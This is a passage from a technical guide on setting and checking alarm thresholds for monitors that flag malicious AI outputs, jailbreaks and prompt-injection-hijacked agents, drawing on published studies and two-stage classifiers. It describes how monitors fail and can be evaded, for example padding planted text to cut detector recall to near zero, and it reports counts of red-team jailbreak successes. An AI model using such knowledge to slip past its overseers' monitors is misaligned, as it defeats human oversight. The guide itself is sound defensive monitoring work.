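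The base rate and the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm affect the choice of threshold only in combination, so an error in one has the same effect as an error in the other. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, threshold 7 minimizes expected loss at any base rate from 0.04% to just under 0.2%, which covers almost all of the range estimated in the previous section.

A team can also apply the rule to each score separately, flagging outputs whose probability of being malicious is above $C_{\text{false}}/(C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{false}})$. When $C_{\text{miss}}/C_{\text{false}}$ is 100, this cut-off is about 1%. In the stream, the team would then flag outputs that score 7, of which 2.4% are malicious, but not those that score 5, of which 0.5% are.

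#### When flagging nothing is cheapest

A team that flags nothing pays $\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}$ per output. A grader improves on this only if

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

For a yes/no grader fixed at threshold 7, the left side is 60, so the grader is worth using only if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the team would do better to switch the grader off. For DeepSeek-V3 with the evidence prompt, whose recall in AutoMonitor-Bench was about 1.3 times its FPR, a miss would have to be more than about 760 times as bad.

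With the full range of scores, flagging nothing is never the best option on the measured figures, because threshold 10 catches five malicious outputs and raises no false alarms. But the true FPR at threshold 10 could be as high as 0.0003, which would mean 30 false alarms. Flagging nothing would then be the best option if a miss is less than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Working to a review budget

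Many teams can't put a price on a miss but know how many flags their reviewers can read. For $N$ outputs and a budget of $B$ reviews, the rule is to use the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$N\left[\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\right] \le B$$

With a budget of 500 reviews in the stream, this gives a threshold of 8 and leaves 260 reviews unused. As in the earlier ROC example, the reviewers can use them on a random 32% of the outputs that score 7, which raises recall to about 0.46.

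The sample should be random because a habit such as reading the shortest outputs first could mean that one kind of attack is never read. A finer score would be better than random sampling if it ranks the tied outputs well.

A review budget implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody has stated one. A team that stops partway through the outputs scoring 7 is acting as if a miss is about as bad as 40 false alarms. If the team believes a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, its budget is too small. It could read the other 559 outputs that score 7 in about 19 hours, at two minutes each, and would find about 14 more malicious outputs.

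The number of flags varies daily, so a fixed threshold will sometimes overfill the queue. The alternative is to review the 500 highest-scoring outputs each day. This always fits the budget, but the effective threshold rises when there are more suspicious outputs than usual, which may be when an attack is under way.

### Fixing recall or the false positive rate

A team can also choose a threshold without knowing the costs or the base rate. It can require a minimum recall and use the highest threshold that reaches it, or set a maximum FPR and use the lowest threshold that stays within it.

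If the team requires a recall of 0.80, it has to use threshold 3, which produces 10,075 flags in the stream. Lowering the requirement to 0.75 allows threshold 5 and cuts the flags by 60%. Teams should therefore always look at the neighbouring thresholds before fixing a recall target.

A maximum FPR suits systems that block outputs automatically, since each false alarm then affects an innocent user. Someone still has to choose the limit. For the invented grader, raising the limit from 0.1% to 1% lowers the threshold from 9 to 7, which catches 40 more malicious outputs but adds 949 false alarms.

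### What convenient rules assume

Software often sets a threshold by maximising a single number, which amounts to assuming a cost ratio that nobody chose.

Youden's J, recall minus FPR, stops rising where the slope of the ROC curve falls below 1. Putting a slope of 1 into the cost formula gives $C_{\text{miss}}/C_{\text{false}} = (1-\pi)/\pi$. Maximising J is therefore right if a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, the number of benign outputs per malicious one in the stream. It gives threshold 3 and about 10,000 flags, 85 of them correct. If malicious outputs became ten times rarer, maximising J would still give threshold 3, which would be right if each miss had also become ten times as bad relative to a false alarm.

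A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated probability makes the opposite assumption, that a miss and a false alarm cost the same.

F1 depends on the mix of outputs in the data:

| Threshold | F1, half of outputs malicious | F1, test set (2% malicious) | F1, stream (0.1% malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.235 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
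| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 3 on balanced data, 7 on the test set, and 8 or 9 in the stream. F1 equals $2\,\text{TP}$ divided by the number of flags plus the number of malicious outputs. Lowering the threshold therefore raises F1 only if the share of malicious outputs among the new flags is more than half the current F1. In the stream, F1 is 0.235 at threshold 9, and 11.8% of the outputs that score 8 are malicious, almost exactly half of 0.235. Thresholds 8 and 9 therefore have almost the same F1, although threshold 8 catches twice as many malicious outputs and raises four times as many false alarms.

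That tie implies that a miss is as bad as about 7.5 false alarms. The best F1 on the test set implies that a miss is as bad as 2.5 false alarms. Both figures depend on how good the grader is and how many malicious outputs are in the data, not on how much harm a miss causes.

SkillGate, a published detector for malicious skill files, shows the same effect. Yang and colleagues fixed its confidence threshold at 0.70 in advance. On their benchmark, where 9.1% of files are malicious, F1 would have been highest at a threshold of about 0.14. Lowering the threshold that far would raise recall from 0.769 to 0.824 and FPR from 1.13% to 1.33%. At the same rates in a stream where 0.1% of files are malicious, the lower threshold would catch about 5.5 more malicious files per 100,000 files and add 200 false alarms, and F1 would fall from 0.118 to 0.109. The change is worthwhile if a miss does more harm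 than 36 false alarms.

They also argue that the threshold doesn't need tuning for each deployment, because FPR stays below 5% for almost every threshold from 0.06 to 0.99. But an FPR of 5% is too high when attacks are rare, since it would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms in the stream.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

SkillGate's threshold of 0.14 is the best one for the particular files in its benchmark, and some of its advantage may be due to luck. Three runs on the same files with the threshold left at 0.70 produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms. Moving to 0.14 changes the average by only about three false alarms.

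A threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Suppose a team tests a grader on ten malicious outputs, with scores fine enough that ties are unlikely, and sets the threshold at the eighth-highest score, for a measured recall of 0.80. A new malicious output is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven intervals the ten scores create, and only eight of those are above the threshold, so expected recall is 8/11, or 0.73. With 200 malicious outputs and a threshold at the 160th-highest score, measured recall is still 0.80 but expected recall is 160/201, or 0.796, so the difference hardly matters.

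A harder problem with limiting FPR is that a threshold's measured FPR can be within the limit when its true FPR is above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 points each. For each one, they picked the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which measures the FPR on five parts of the data and averages the results, did no better. Both methods pick a threshold whose estimated FPR is right at the limit, so the true FPR is above the limit about half the time. Threshold 7 in the running example has the same problem, since its measured FPR is exactly 1%.

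The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the test set and measure its recall and FPR on another. This gives an unbiased measurement, but the FPR may be over the limit. If the team then chooses a new threshold, it needs a third set of data to check it. Splitting also leaves fewer malicious outputs for each step.

#### A limit that holds with 95% confidence

Tong and colleagues propose leaving a margin, whose size depends on the number of benign examples. They name the approach after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, who designed tests that cap one kind of error and then minimise the other. For a grader, the steps are:

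1. Score $n$ benign outputs that nobody used to write or tune the grader's instructions.
2. Choose the FPR limit $\alpha$ and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of exceeding it, such as 5%.
3. Find the largest number of false alarms, $m$, for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta$$

4. Use the lowest threshold that raises at most $m$ false alarms on the $n$ outputs.

The sum is the chance that a grader whose true FPR is exactly $\alpha$ would raise $m$ false alarms or fewer. If even $m = 0$ fails the condition, there is too little data to support any threshold. The smallest workable sample is therefore

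$$n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% with 95% confidence requires 2,995 benign outputs with no false positives, which is approximately what the rule of three gives. Showing that it is below 1% requires 299.

The running example has 10,000 benign outputs. For a limit of 1%, the method allows at most 83 false alarms. Threshold 7 produced 100, so the team has to use threshold 8, which lowers recall from 0.60 to 0.40. For a limit of 0.1%, the method allows at most four. Threshold 9 produced five, so only threshold 10 qualifies, and recall drops from 0.20 to 0.05.

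More benign data would help in the second case. With 20,000 benign outputs, the method would allow 12 false alarms, and threshold 9 would raise 10 if its false alarm rate stayed the same. But if the true FPR at threshold 7 is 1%, that threshold is unlikely to pass a 1% limit even with more data. A team that wants threshold 7 should accept a slightly higher limit.

The method picks a benign score as the cut-off, and its guarantee covers only outputs that score strictly above it, which matters when scores are tied. For the 1% limit, the cut-off is 7, so the grader may flag scores of 8 and up. Flagging the 7s as well would bring back all 100 false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* corrected the same comparison between score and cut-off in its code, although the correction didn't change any decisions.

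That study also shows what to do with too few examples. One of its test sets had only 23 independent benign cases, and at least 29 are needed to support even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. The researchers therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

The benign examples must be independent draws from the same population as the benign outputs in deployment. They must also be in the unit that sets off an alarm. If a grader checks every step of an agent's run and any flagged step stops the run, an FPR of $p$ per step becomes

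$$1-(1-p)^k$$

for a run of $k$ steps, if the errors are independent. At 1% per step, 18% of benign runs with 20 steps would set off an alarm. The team should give each benign run its highest step score and choose the threshold from those.

Malicious outputs mislabelled as benign usually make the threshold higher than it needs to be, because they have high scores. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts for such errors by choosing a lower threshold, and proves that the FPR stays within the limit with high probability. Rereading the flagged outputs, as suggested earlier, is usually simpler.

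#### Conformal risk control

Another method gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, can limit either the miss rate or the FPR. It uses the most extreme threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the measured error rate on $n$ examples of the relevant class. The formula adds one imaginary example that the grader gets wrong. For ten malicious outputs with two misses, it gives (2 + 1)/11 = 0.27, which is exactly the expected miss rate on new outputs.

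For an FPR limit of 0.1% on the running example's 10,000 benign outputs, threshold 9 qualifies because it gives (5 + 1)/10,001 = 0.0006, whereas the team had to use threshold 10 with the 95% guarantee. For a limit of 1%, threshold 7 narrowly fails because it gives 101/10,001 = 0.0101. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 benign outputs, about a third of what the 95% guarantee requires.

The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the data sets the team might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to cap the share of tumour pixels missed in medical images at 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A company that sets one threshold and uses it for months should generally prefer the 95% version.

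*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of guarantee on monitors that raise an alarm as soon as the score at any step crosses a threshold. Both kept false alarms within their targets. The version that holds on average caught more unsafe outputs in the maths experiment, as expected from its looser margin. Detection also depended on the quality of the scores. The monitors caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in one data set using scores from a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in another using scores from Llama Guard. One experiment used false alarm targets of 5% to 50%, which are far too high for a stream in which attacks are rare.

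#### Guarantees for precision

Conformal risk control requires an error rate that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. FPR and recall do this, but precision may not. If a few benign outputs have the highest scores, precision starts at zero and rises as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by any amount when the error rate can both rise and fall.

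Later work relaxes this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that, with $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ examples, the error rate exceeds its target by at most order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives guarantees from how little the result changes when one example is added or removed. A third method, Learn-Then-Test, described in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), tests each threshold separately and makes the tests stricter to account for how many there are.

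None of this makes a precision guarantee from an enriched test set valid at the deployment base rate, so limits on recall and FPR are safer.

Separate tests are also useful for choosing among several versions of a grader. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes many prompts for a general-purpose model, keeps those whose miss rate passes such a test, and picks the one that lets through the most benign queries. The simplest correction for testing several candidates divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 prompts, each has to pass at $\delta$ = 0.25% instead of 5%, so supporting an FPR below 0.1% takes at least 5,989 benign outputs instead of 2,995.

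### Leaving uncertain cases to people

A grader with two thresholds can pass outputs that score below the lower one, block those that score above the upper one, and abstain on the rest, leaving them to a reviewer.

If a review costs $R$, a miss $M$ and a wrongful block $W$, and reviewers are always right, an output with probability $p$ of being malicious should go to a reviewer when

$$\frac{R}{M} < p < 1-\frac{R}{W}$$

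Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 reviews and a wrongful block is as bad as 20. Outputs with less than a 1% chance of being malicious should then pass, those above 95% should be blocked, and the rest should go to reviewers. In the stream, 2.4% of outputs scoring 7 are malicious, rising to 23% at score 9, so outputs with scores from 7 to 9 should be reviewed. At score 10 the measured share is 100%, but the true share could be as low as 14%, so the team should review those outputs too until it has more data.

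*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example of this from the Python library MAPIE, uses much easier data. It simulates a judge that looks for made-up answers in a set where half are made up. The goal is at least 80% precision for the "made-up" verdict, with 90% confidence. The method set the judge to abstain on scores between 0.4 and 0.5. On new data, the judge had 87% precision and abstained on 8% of answers. With a naive choice based only on the measured rates, the judge never abstained, and its precision fell from 83% to 81%.

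If only 0.1% of answers in this example were made up, precision at the same upper threshold would be 0.7%, based on the distributions that MAPIE used to simulate the scores. Reaching 80% precision would require an upper threshold of about 0.97, and the judge would then catch only about 8% of the made-up answers.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a team wants about half of its flags to be right and at least 40% of malicious outputs caught. No threshold in the running example meets both goals, because only threshold 10 has a precision above 29%, and its recall is 5%. The team needs a better grader or a second check on the outputs that the current grader flags.

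Take the 1,059 flags at threshold 7 and a slower, more careful grader that confirms 80% of the malicious ones:

| Share of false alarms that the second check confirms | Malicious outputs left | False alarms left | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 48 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

In the first row, the pair of graders raises as many false alarms as a threshold of 9 does alone but catches 48 malicious outputs instead of 20. In the second row, the extra check adds almost nothing, because the team could have had about the same recall and FPR by flagging every output that scores 8 or more and a random three eighths of those that score 7.

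The team must therefore measure the second grader's error rates on outputs that the first one flagged. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary traffic could easily confirm half of the first grader's false alarms, since these are the benign outputs that look most malicious, and two models often make the same mistakes. The running example's test set has only 100 benign outputs that score 7 or more. If the second grader confirms five of them, its true false-positive rate on such outputs could be from 1.6% to 11%, which puts precision between 0.30 and 0.75. The team can collect more of these benign outputs by saving the false alarms that reviewers find in real traffic.

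SkillGate's figures resemble the first row. Its pattern search flags 90% of malicious files and 27.1% of benign ones. The LLM grader then confirms 85% of the malicious files it receives but only 4% of the benign ones. Skipping the pattern search and sending every file in full to the same LLM raised recall slightly, from 0.769 to 0.804, but took three times as many calls.

#### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

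Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published flag rates from real traffic for two systems of this kind. Both look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version in which a small model reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a model that uses roughly three times as much compute. Together, the two models refused 0.036% of production traffic.

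They chose the two thresholds by different rules. The first stage had to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal red-teaming, which is a recall rule. The second, used alone, had to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is close to an FPR rule because nearly all of those conversations are harmless. The division is sensible because a false alarm in the first stage only triggers another model call, while an attack it misses never reaches the second stage.

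The later version replaces the small model with a probe on the protected model's activations, which takes almost no extra compute. When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. Anthropic ran this system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. In a stream of 100,000 exchanges, the second classifier would read about 5,500 and the system would flag 50 for refusal.

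A flag rate of 0.05% means the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, however common attacks are. The flag rate alone isn't enough to calculate precision, because the paper doesn't report how many of the refused exchanges were harmful. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the system caught every harmful exchange, precision would be 2%.

The evidence on recall comes from paid attackers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the later system and five in 569,000 on the earlier one. These counts are too small to show which system is more robust, but the later one costs about an eighth as much to run.

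#### Checking the outputs that pass

The second grader can instead read the outputs that the first one does not flag, so that an output is flagged if either grader flags it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this arrangement "screen" and the usual one "confirm".

Screening raises recall instead of precision. At threshold 7, the second grader would have to read the 98,941 outputs that the first grader didn't flag. If it caught half of the 40 malicious outputs among them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the benign ones, recall would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 and the number of flags from 1,059 to about 1,178. This is a far better tradeoff than lowering the threshold to 3, but it requires running the second grader on 99% of outputs.

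The costs and benefits have to come from the same arrangement. An earlier implementation that the study criticises combined the detections of "screen" with the much lower cost of "confirm". It also estimated how many attacks the second stage caught by using a formula instead of that stage's predictions, and the formula could give a negative number. The study instead ran both stages on the same examples and counted the final decisions, which also accounts for any mistakes the two stages share.

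## Checking the threshold on new models, tasks and traffic

At threshold 7, the invented grader has a recall of 0.60 and an FPR of 1% on its test set. The choice of threshold relied on both rates staying the same in deployment, where users, models and attackers all change.

If only the base rate changes, recall and FPR stay the same. Suppose malicious outputs become five times as common, so the stream contains 500 instead of 100. The grader catches 300 and raises 995 false alarms, so precision rises from 5.7% to 23%. The team may now prefer a lower threshold, which it can choose using the old recall and FPR.

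The measured recall and FPR may no longer be accurate if the outputs or the grader change. A new model may write code that looks more suspicious, users may bring tasks that the test set lacks, or a provider may update the grader. Any of these can shift the scores within each class, so the team has to measure both rates again.

The flag rate can't distinguish these cases. The fivefold rise in malicious outputs increases the number of flags from 1,059 to 1,295, but so would a rise in FPR from 1% to 1.24%. Reviewers can distinguish them because they would find 300 malicious outputs among the flags in the first case and 60 in the second.

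### A study of detectors for hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested how well detectors of hijacked agents perform with rare attacks, unfamiliar tools and a new benchmark. They began with the audit mentioned earlier, which covered eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in these evaluations. None varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some evaluations.

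Abbasi and colleagues' own study used two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs, generated by a Llama model, in five domains with separate tools: email, banking, web, coding and medicine. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models. The US standards agency NIST describes its scenarios as ones in which an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an attack that tries to redirect it. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 benign ones, and scored 4,987 failed attacks separately.

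They trained several detectors on AgentDrift and fixed each threshold before testing, at the score that caught 80% of the training attacks. These are the results on AgentDrift's own test runs:

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | Ten features, such as the number of tool calls | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
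| Combined regression | The same features and a count of each tool | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence network | The same features and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Word-counting classifier | The full text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | 1.000 |

The combined regression has a respectable AUROC but raises about 12 false alarms for each attack it catches. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only one flag in 250 would be correct. At a 2% attack rate, its precision falls from 0.117 with no hard negatives to 0.039 when all the negatives are hard.

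### Three failures on unfamiliar data

Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of the tools from the trained detectors, and separately moved the detectors to AgentDojo, where only 7 of the 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift. Three of the results look quite different on a chart of flag rates:

| Detector and test | Benign runs flagged | Hijacked runs flagged | AUROC | Could a new threshold help? |
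|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined regression, all tool names hidden | 65.7% | Not reported | 0.787 | Yes |
| Word-counting classifier, moved to AgentDojo | None | None | 0.520 | No |
| Combined regression, moved to AgentDojo | 22.4% | 22.5% | 0.473 | No |

With the tool names hidden, the regression still ranks attacked runs above benign ones fairly well, but its threshold is far too low. Even with perfect recall, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be at most 3%. When the regression recognises no tools, the tool part of its input is the same for every run. In tests with a whole domain held out, this constant multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven compared with the average training run. Multiplying every run's odds by the same factor doesn't change their order, but it can push most of them over the threshold.

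The word-counting classifier flags nothing on AgentDojo, and its AUROC there is within the range expected from chance. Lowering the threshold would therefore only add uninformative flags.

The regression's failure on AgentDojo is the easiest to overlook. It would flag about 20% of runs on AgentDrift at a 2% attack rate, and it flags about 22% on AgentDojo. A team that monitored only the flag rate would not notice that the flags no longer distinguished attacks from benign runs. To detect this, the team would need labelled examples and the signal tests described earlier.

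New tools can also change which detector is best. The sequence network initially had the highest AUROC of the three detectors that don't read the full text, but its AUROC fell to 0.674, the lowest of the three, when all tool names were hidden. The behaviour-only regression stayed at 0.830 because it never used tool names. The ranking began to reverse when roughly half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools.

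Abbasi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by randomly hiding 20% of the tool names during training. The sequence network's AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its FPR stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% instead of climbing to 73.7%.

But familiar inputs don't guarantee a stable threshold. Another detector converted each step's text into a list of numbers, so it could process an unknown tool name like any other text. Its FPR was 0.1% on AgentDrift but between 4.6% and 10.6% in three held-out domains. In the other two held-out domains, its recall fell to 0.345 and 0.620. No single change to the threshold could have fixed both the higher FPR and the lower recall.

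### Shortcuts that made detectors look near perfect

The word-counting classifier did so well on AgentDrift because the benchmark's generator used a different template for each kind of run. The token "2026" is only one of many clues. Removing all digits or replacing the names changed the AUROC by at most 0.001.

The shortcut in AgentDojo is the five fixed attack phrases that appear in nearly all of its hijacked runs. These phrases also appear in 94.7% of failed attacks, so a rule that looks for them mostly detects attempted attacks and can't show whether the agent obeyed.

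Attackers can partly control some shortcuts, such as the length of the text that tools return, which the behaviour-based detectors relied on heavily. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the combined regression's recall from 0.771 to 0.033 and the sequence network's from 0.682 to zero. Abbasi and colleagues changed the recorded runs without rerunning the agents, so they don't know whether the padded attacks would still have worked.

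Detectors trained on AgentDojo itself had AUROCs from 0.741 to 0.996 there, much better than those trained on AgentDrift, so AgentDojo runs can be classified. But the two benchmarks differ in tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so we can't tell from the study which difference caused the failures.

### An LLM monitor with two different models

The study also included AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. A yes at any step flags the whole run. Nobody trained this monitor on either benchmark, and its input excludes the planted text.

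On AgentDojo it had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The released decision rule gave much less consistent results:

| Model | Benchmark | Recall | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 (0.064 to 0.082) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 (0.071 to 0.141) |
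| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 (0.049 to 0.060) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 (0.203 to 0.591) |

With Claude, the same prompt and rule had an FPR eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. AgentDrift deliberately includes hard negatives, which probably explain some of the difference. But a team that had tested only on AgentDojo would still have greatly underestimated its FPR on AgentDrift.

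The interval around 0.320 is wide because AgentDojo has few benign runs. An FPR of 3.8% on 392 runs means about 15 false alarms. Some of these came from refusals, because Claude declined to answer 174 times and the rule counts an unusable reply as a flag. Excluding the refusals lowers the FPR to 2.8%. If recall stayed the same, precision at a 2% attack rate would rise to about 0.39.

The results may overstate the monitor's performance. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark, and Llama 3.3 70B also generated the AgentDrift runs. The study did not test attackers who adapted to the detectors. Abbasi and colleagues registered their predictions for the monitor beforehand, although most of their other analyses repeated work whose approximate results were already known. They expected the upper limit on precision to stay below 0.5 on both benchmarks.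 It did with Llama, but it reached 0.591 with Claude on AgentDojo.

### Thresholds set on the wrong traffic

Thresholds often fail because the benign examples used to set them are tidier than real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They set thresholds for an FPR of 5% using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector for Llama 2 then flagged 23.6% of benign prompts in ToxicChat and 20.0% in WildChat, two collections of real user prompts. Chance alone probably doesn't explain these rates, since a threshold set on 200 prompts would rarely have a true FPR above about 9%.

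The false-positive rate on new traffic can also depend on the model under test. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-similarity guardrail used a threshold that produced no alarms on 192 benign calibration examples for either of two models, Luna and Sol. By the rule of three, the FPR on similar examples should have been below about 1.6%. On 192 new benign examples with different request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's replies and 69 of Sol's. Raising the threshold to eliminate the calibration alarms had also cut recall on Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

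The best threshold can vary widely between datasets. For a classifier of malicious prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Some of that variation may come from differences in the share of malicious prompts, because a threshold chosen using F1 depends on that share.

Keeping the error rate well below the limit can help a threshold hold up on new data. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, with an error limit of 15%. When the researchers applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the error rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The original error rates had been well below the limit, so they had room to rise. This margin made the system less efficient, and the formal guarantee no longer applied on the new data.

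### The essay detectors in DACTYL

Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, give a stark example from outside safety. They trained classifiers to recognise AI-written text and chose thresholds on DACTYL's student essays. They then applied the same thresholds to 3,958 human essays and 5,120 AI-written ones from other datasets. These are the results for thresholds meant to keep the FPR below 1%:

| Classifier | FPR, DACTYL essays | Recall, DACTYL essays | FPR, new essays | Recall, new essays |
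|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.99% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| DeBERTa | 0.99% | 96.2% | 3.0% | 89.0% |

ModernBERT was slightly better on DACTYL but useless at this threshold on the new essays, where it flagged a larger share of human essays than AI-written ones. Its precision on the new essays was 56%, no better than random flagging, because 56% of them were AI-written.

A higher threshold would have solved only part of the problem. ModernBERT's threshold was 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 100, and raising it to 50 still left an FPR of 91%. Thorat and Caines also report a partial area under the ROC curve for the new essays, which implies that an even higher threshold would have caught at least 56% of the AI-written essays at an FPR of 30%. The highest scores therefore still carried some signal, but an FPR of 30% is too high for accusing students of cheating.

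Thorat and Caines credit DeBERTa's better result largely to its training method, which directly rewards good ranking at low FPRs. But the comparison is between two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the method. The researchers also trained each model with and without this method. With it, DeBERTa and ModernBERT ranked the new essays better, but a third model, distilRoBERTa, ranked them worse.

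### Recalibrating without labels

When a grader starts flagging too much, raising the threshold can return the flag rate to its old value. This needs no labels and brings the reviewers' workload back down, but it may not restore recall.

Suppose the invented grader gives a new model's benign code higher suspicion scores. The FPR rises from 1% to 4% at threshold 7 and from 0.2% to 1% at threshold 8, while malicious outputs score as before. The grader now flags 4,056 outputs at threshold 7. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces that to 1,039, close to the original 1,059, but the grader then catches 40 malicious outputs instead of 60.

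If the scores had lost all signal, keeping 1,059 flags would catch about one malicious output, and the flag rate would look perfectly healthy.

Abbasi and colleagues tried this fix on domains absent from their detectors' training data. For each domain, they used 200 unlabelled runs to set a threshold that reproduced the old flag rate. The combined regression's FPR fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. For the sequence network at a 2% attack rate, recall fell to between 0.123 and 0.273. They added the sequence network analysis after seeing related results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The drop in recall is still plausible, because when nearly all runs are benign, matching the flag rate mostly controls the FPR and does not prevent recall from falling.

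A threshold set from known benign examples alone can still fail when the benign data changes. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested such a rule and found that, after a change in the benign data, its recall on a set of jailbreak prompts was 0.03, when 0.25 was possible.

Matching the flag rate is also risky during an attack. If 1% of the stream became malicious, the invented grader would flag 1,590 outputs at threshold 7 and catch 60% of the malicious ones. Adjusting the threshold to hold the count at 1,059 flags would cut recall to about 49%. A team can match the flag rate for a few days to keep the review queue manageable, but it should label some outputs before relying on the new threshold.

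### Checks for a grader in use

A live grader needs several checks because each kind of change leaves a different trace:

| Change in the stream at threshold 7 | Scores on fixed controls | Flags per 100,000 outputs | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 1,059 | 5.7% |
| Base rate doubles to 0.2% | Same | 1,118 | 11% |
| New traffic doubles the FPR to 2% | Same | 2,058 | 2.9% |
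| Subtler attacks halve recall to 0.30 | Same | 1,029 | 2.9% |
| A grader update doubles the FPR to 2% | Higher | 2,058 | 2.9% |

#### Fixed control examples

The controls are a set of outputs with trusted labels that the live grader rescores at regular intervals. Because the outputs never change, only a change in the grader can move their scores systematically. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used such a set to tell whether a fall in an AI product's ratings came from the product or from the model that rated it. When the rating model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the rating model as the cause in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt changed the ratings, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

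Checking the controls repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, because a test with a 5% error rate can be wrong each time someone runs it. Li ran such a test after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. Let $g_i$ be the gap between the grader's score and the human label on the $i$th control, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $g_0$ be the average gap at the start. The running total is

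$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\lambda_i\,(g_0-g_i)\right]$$

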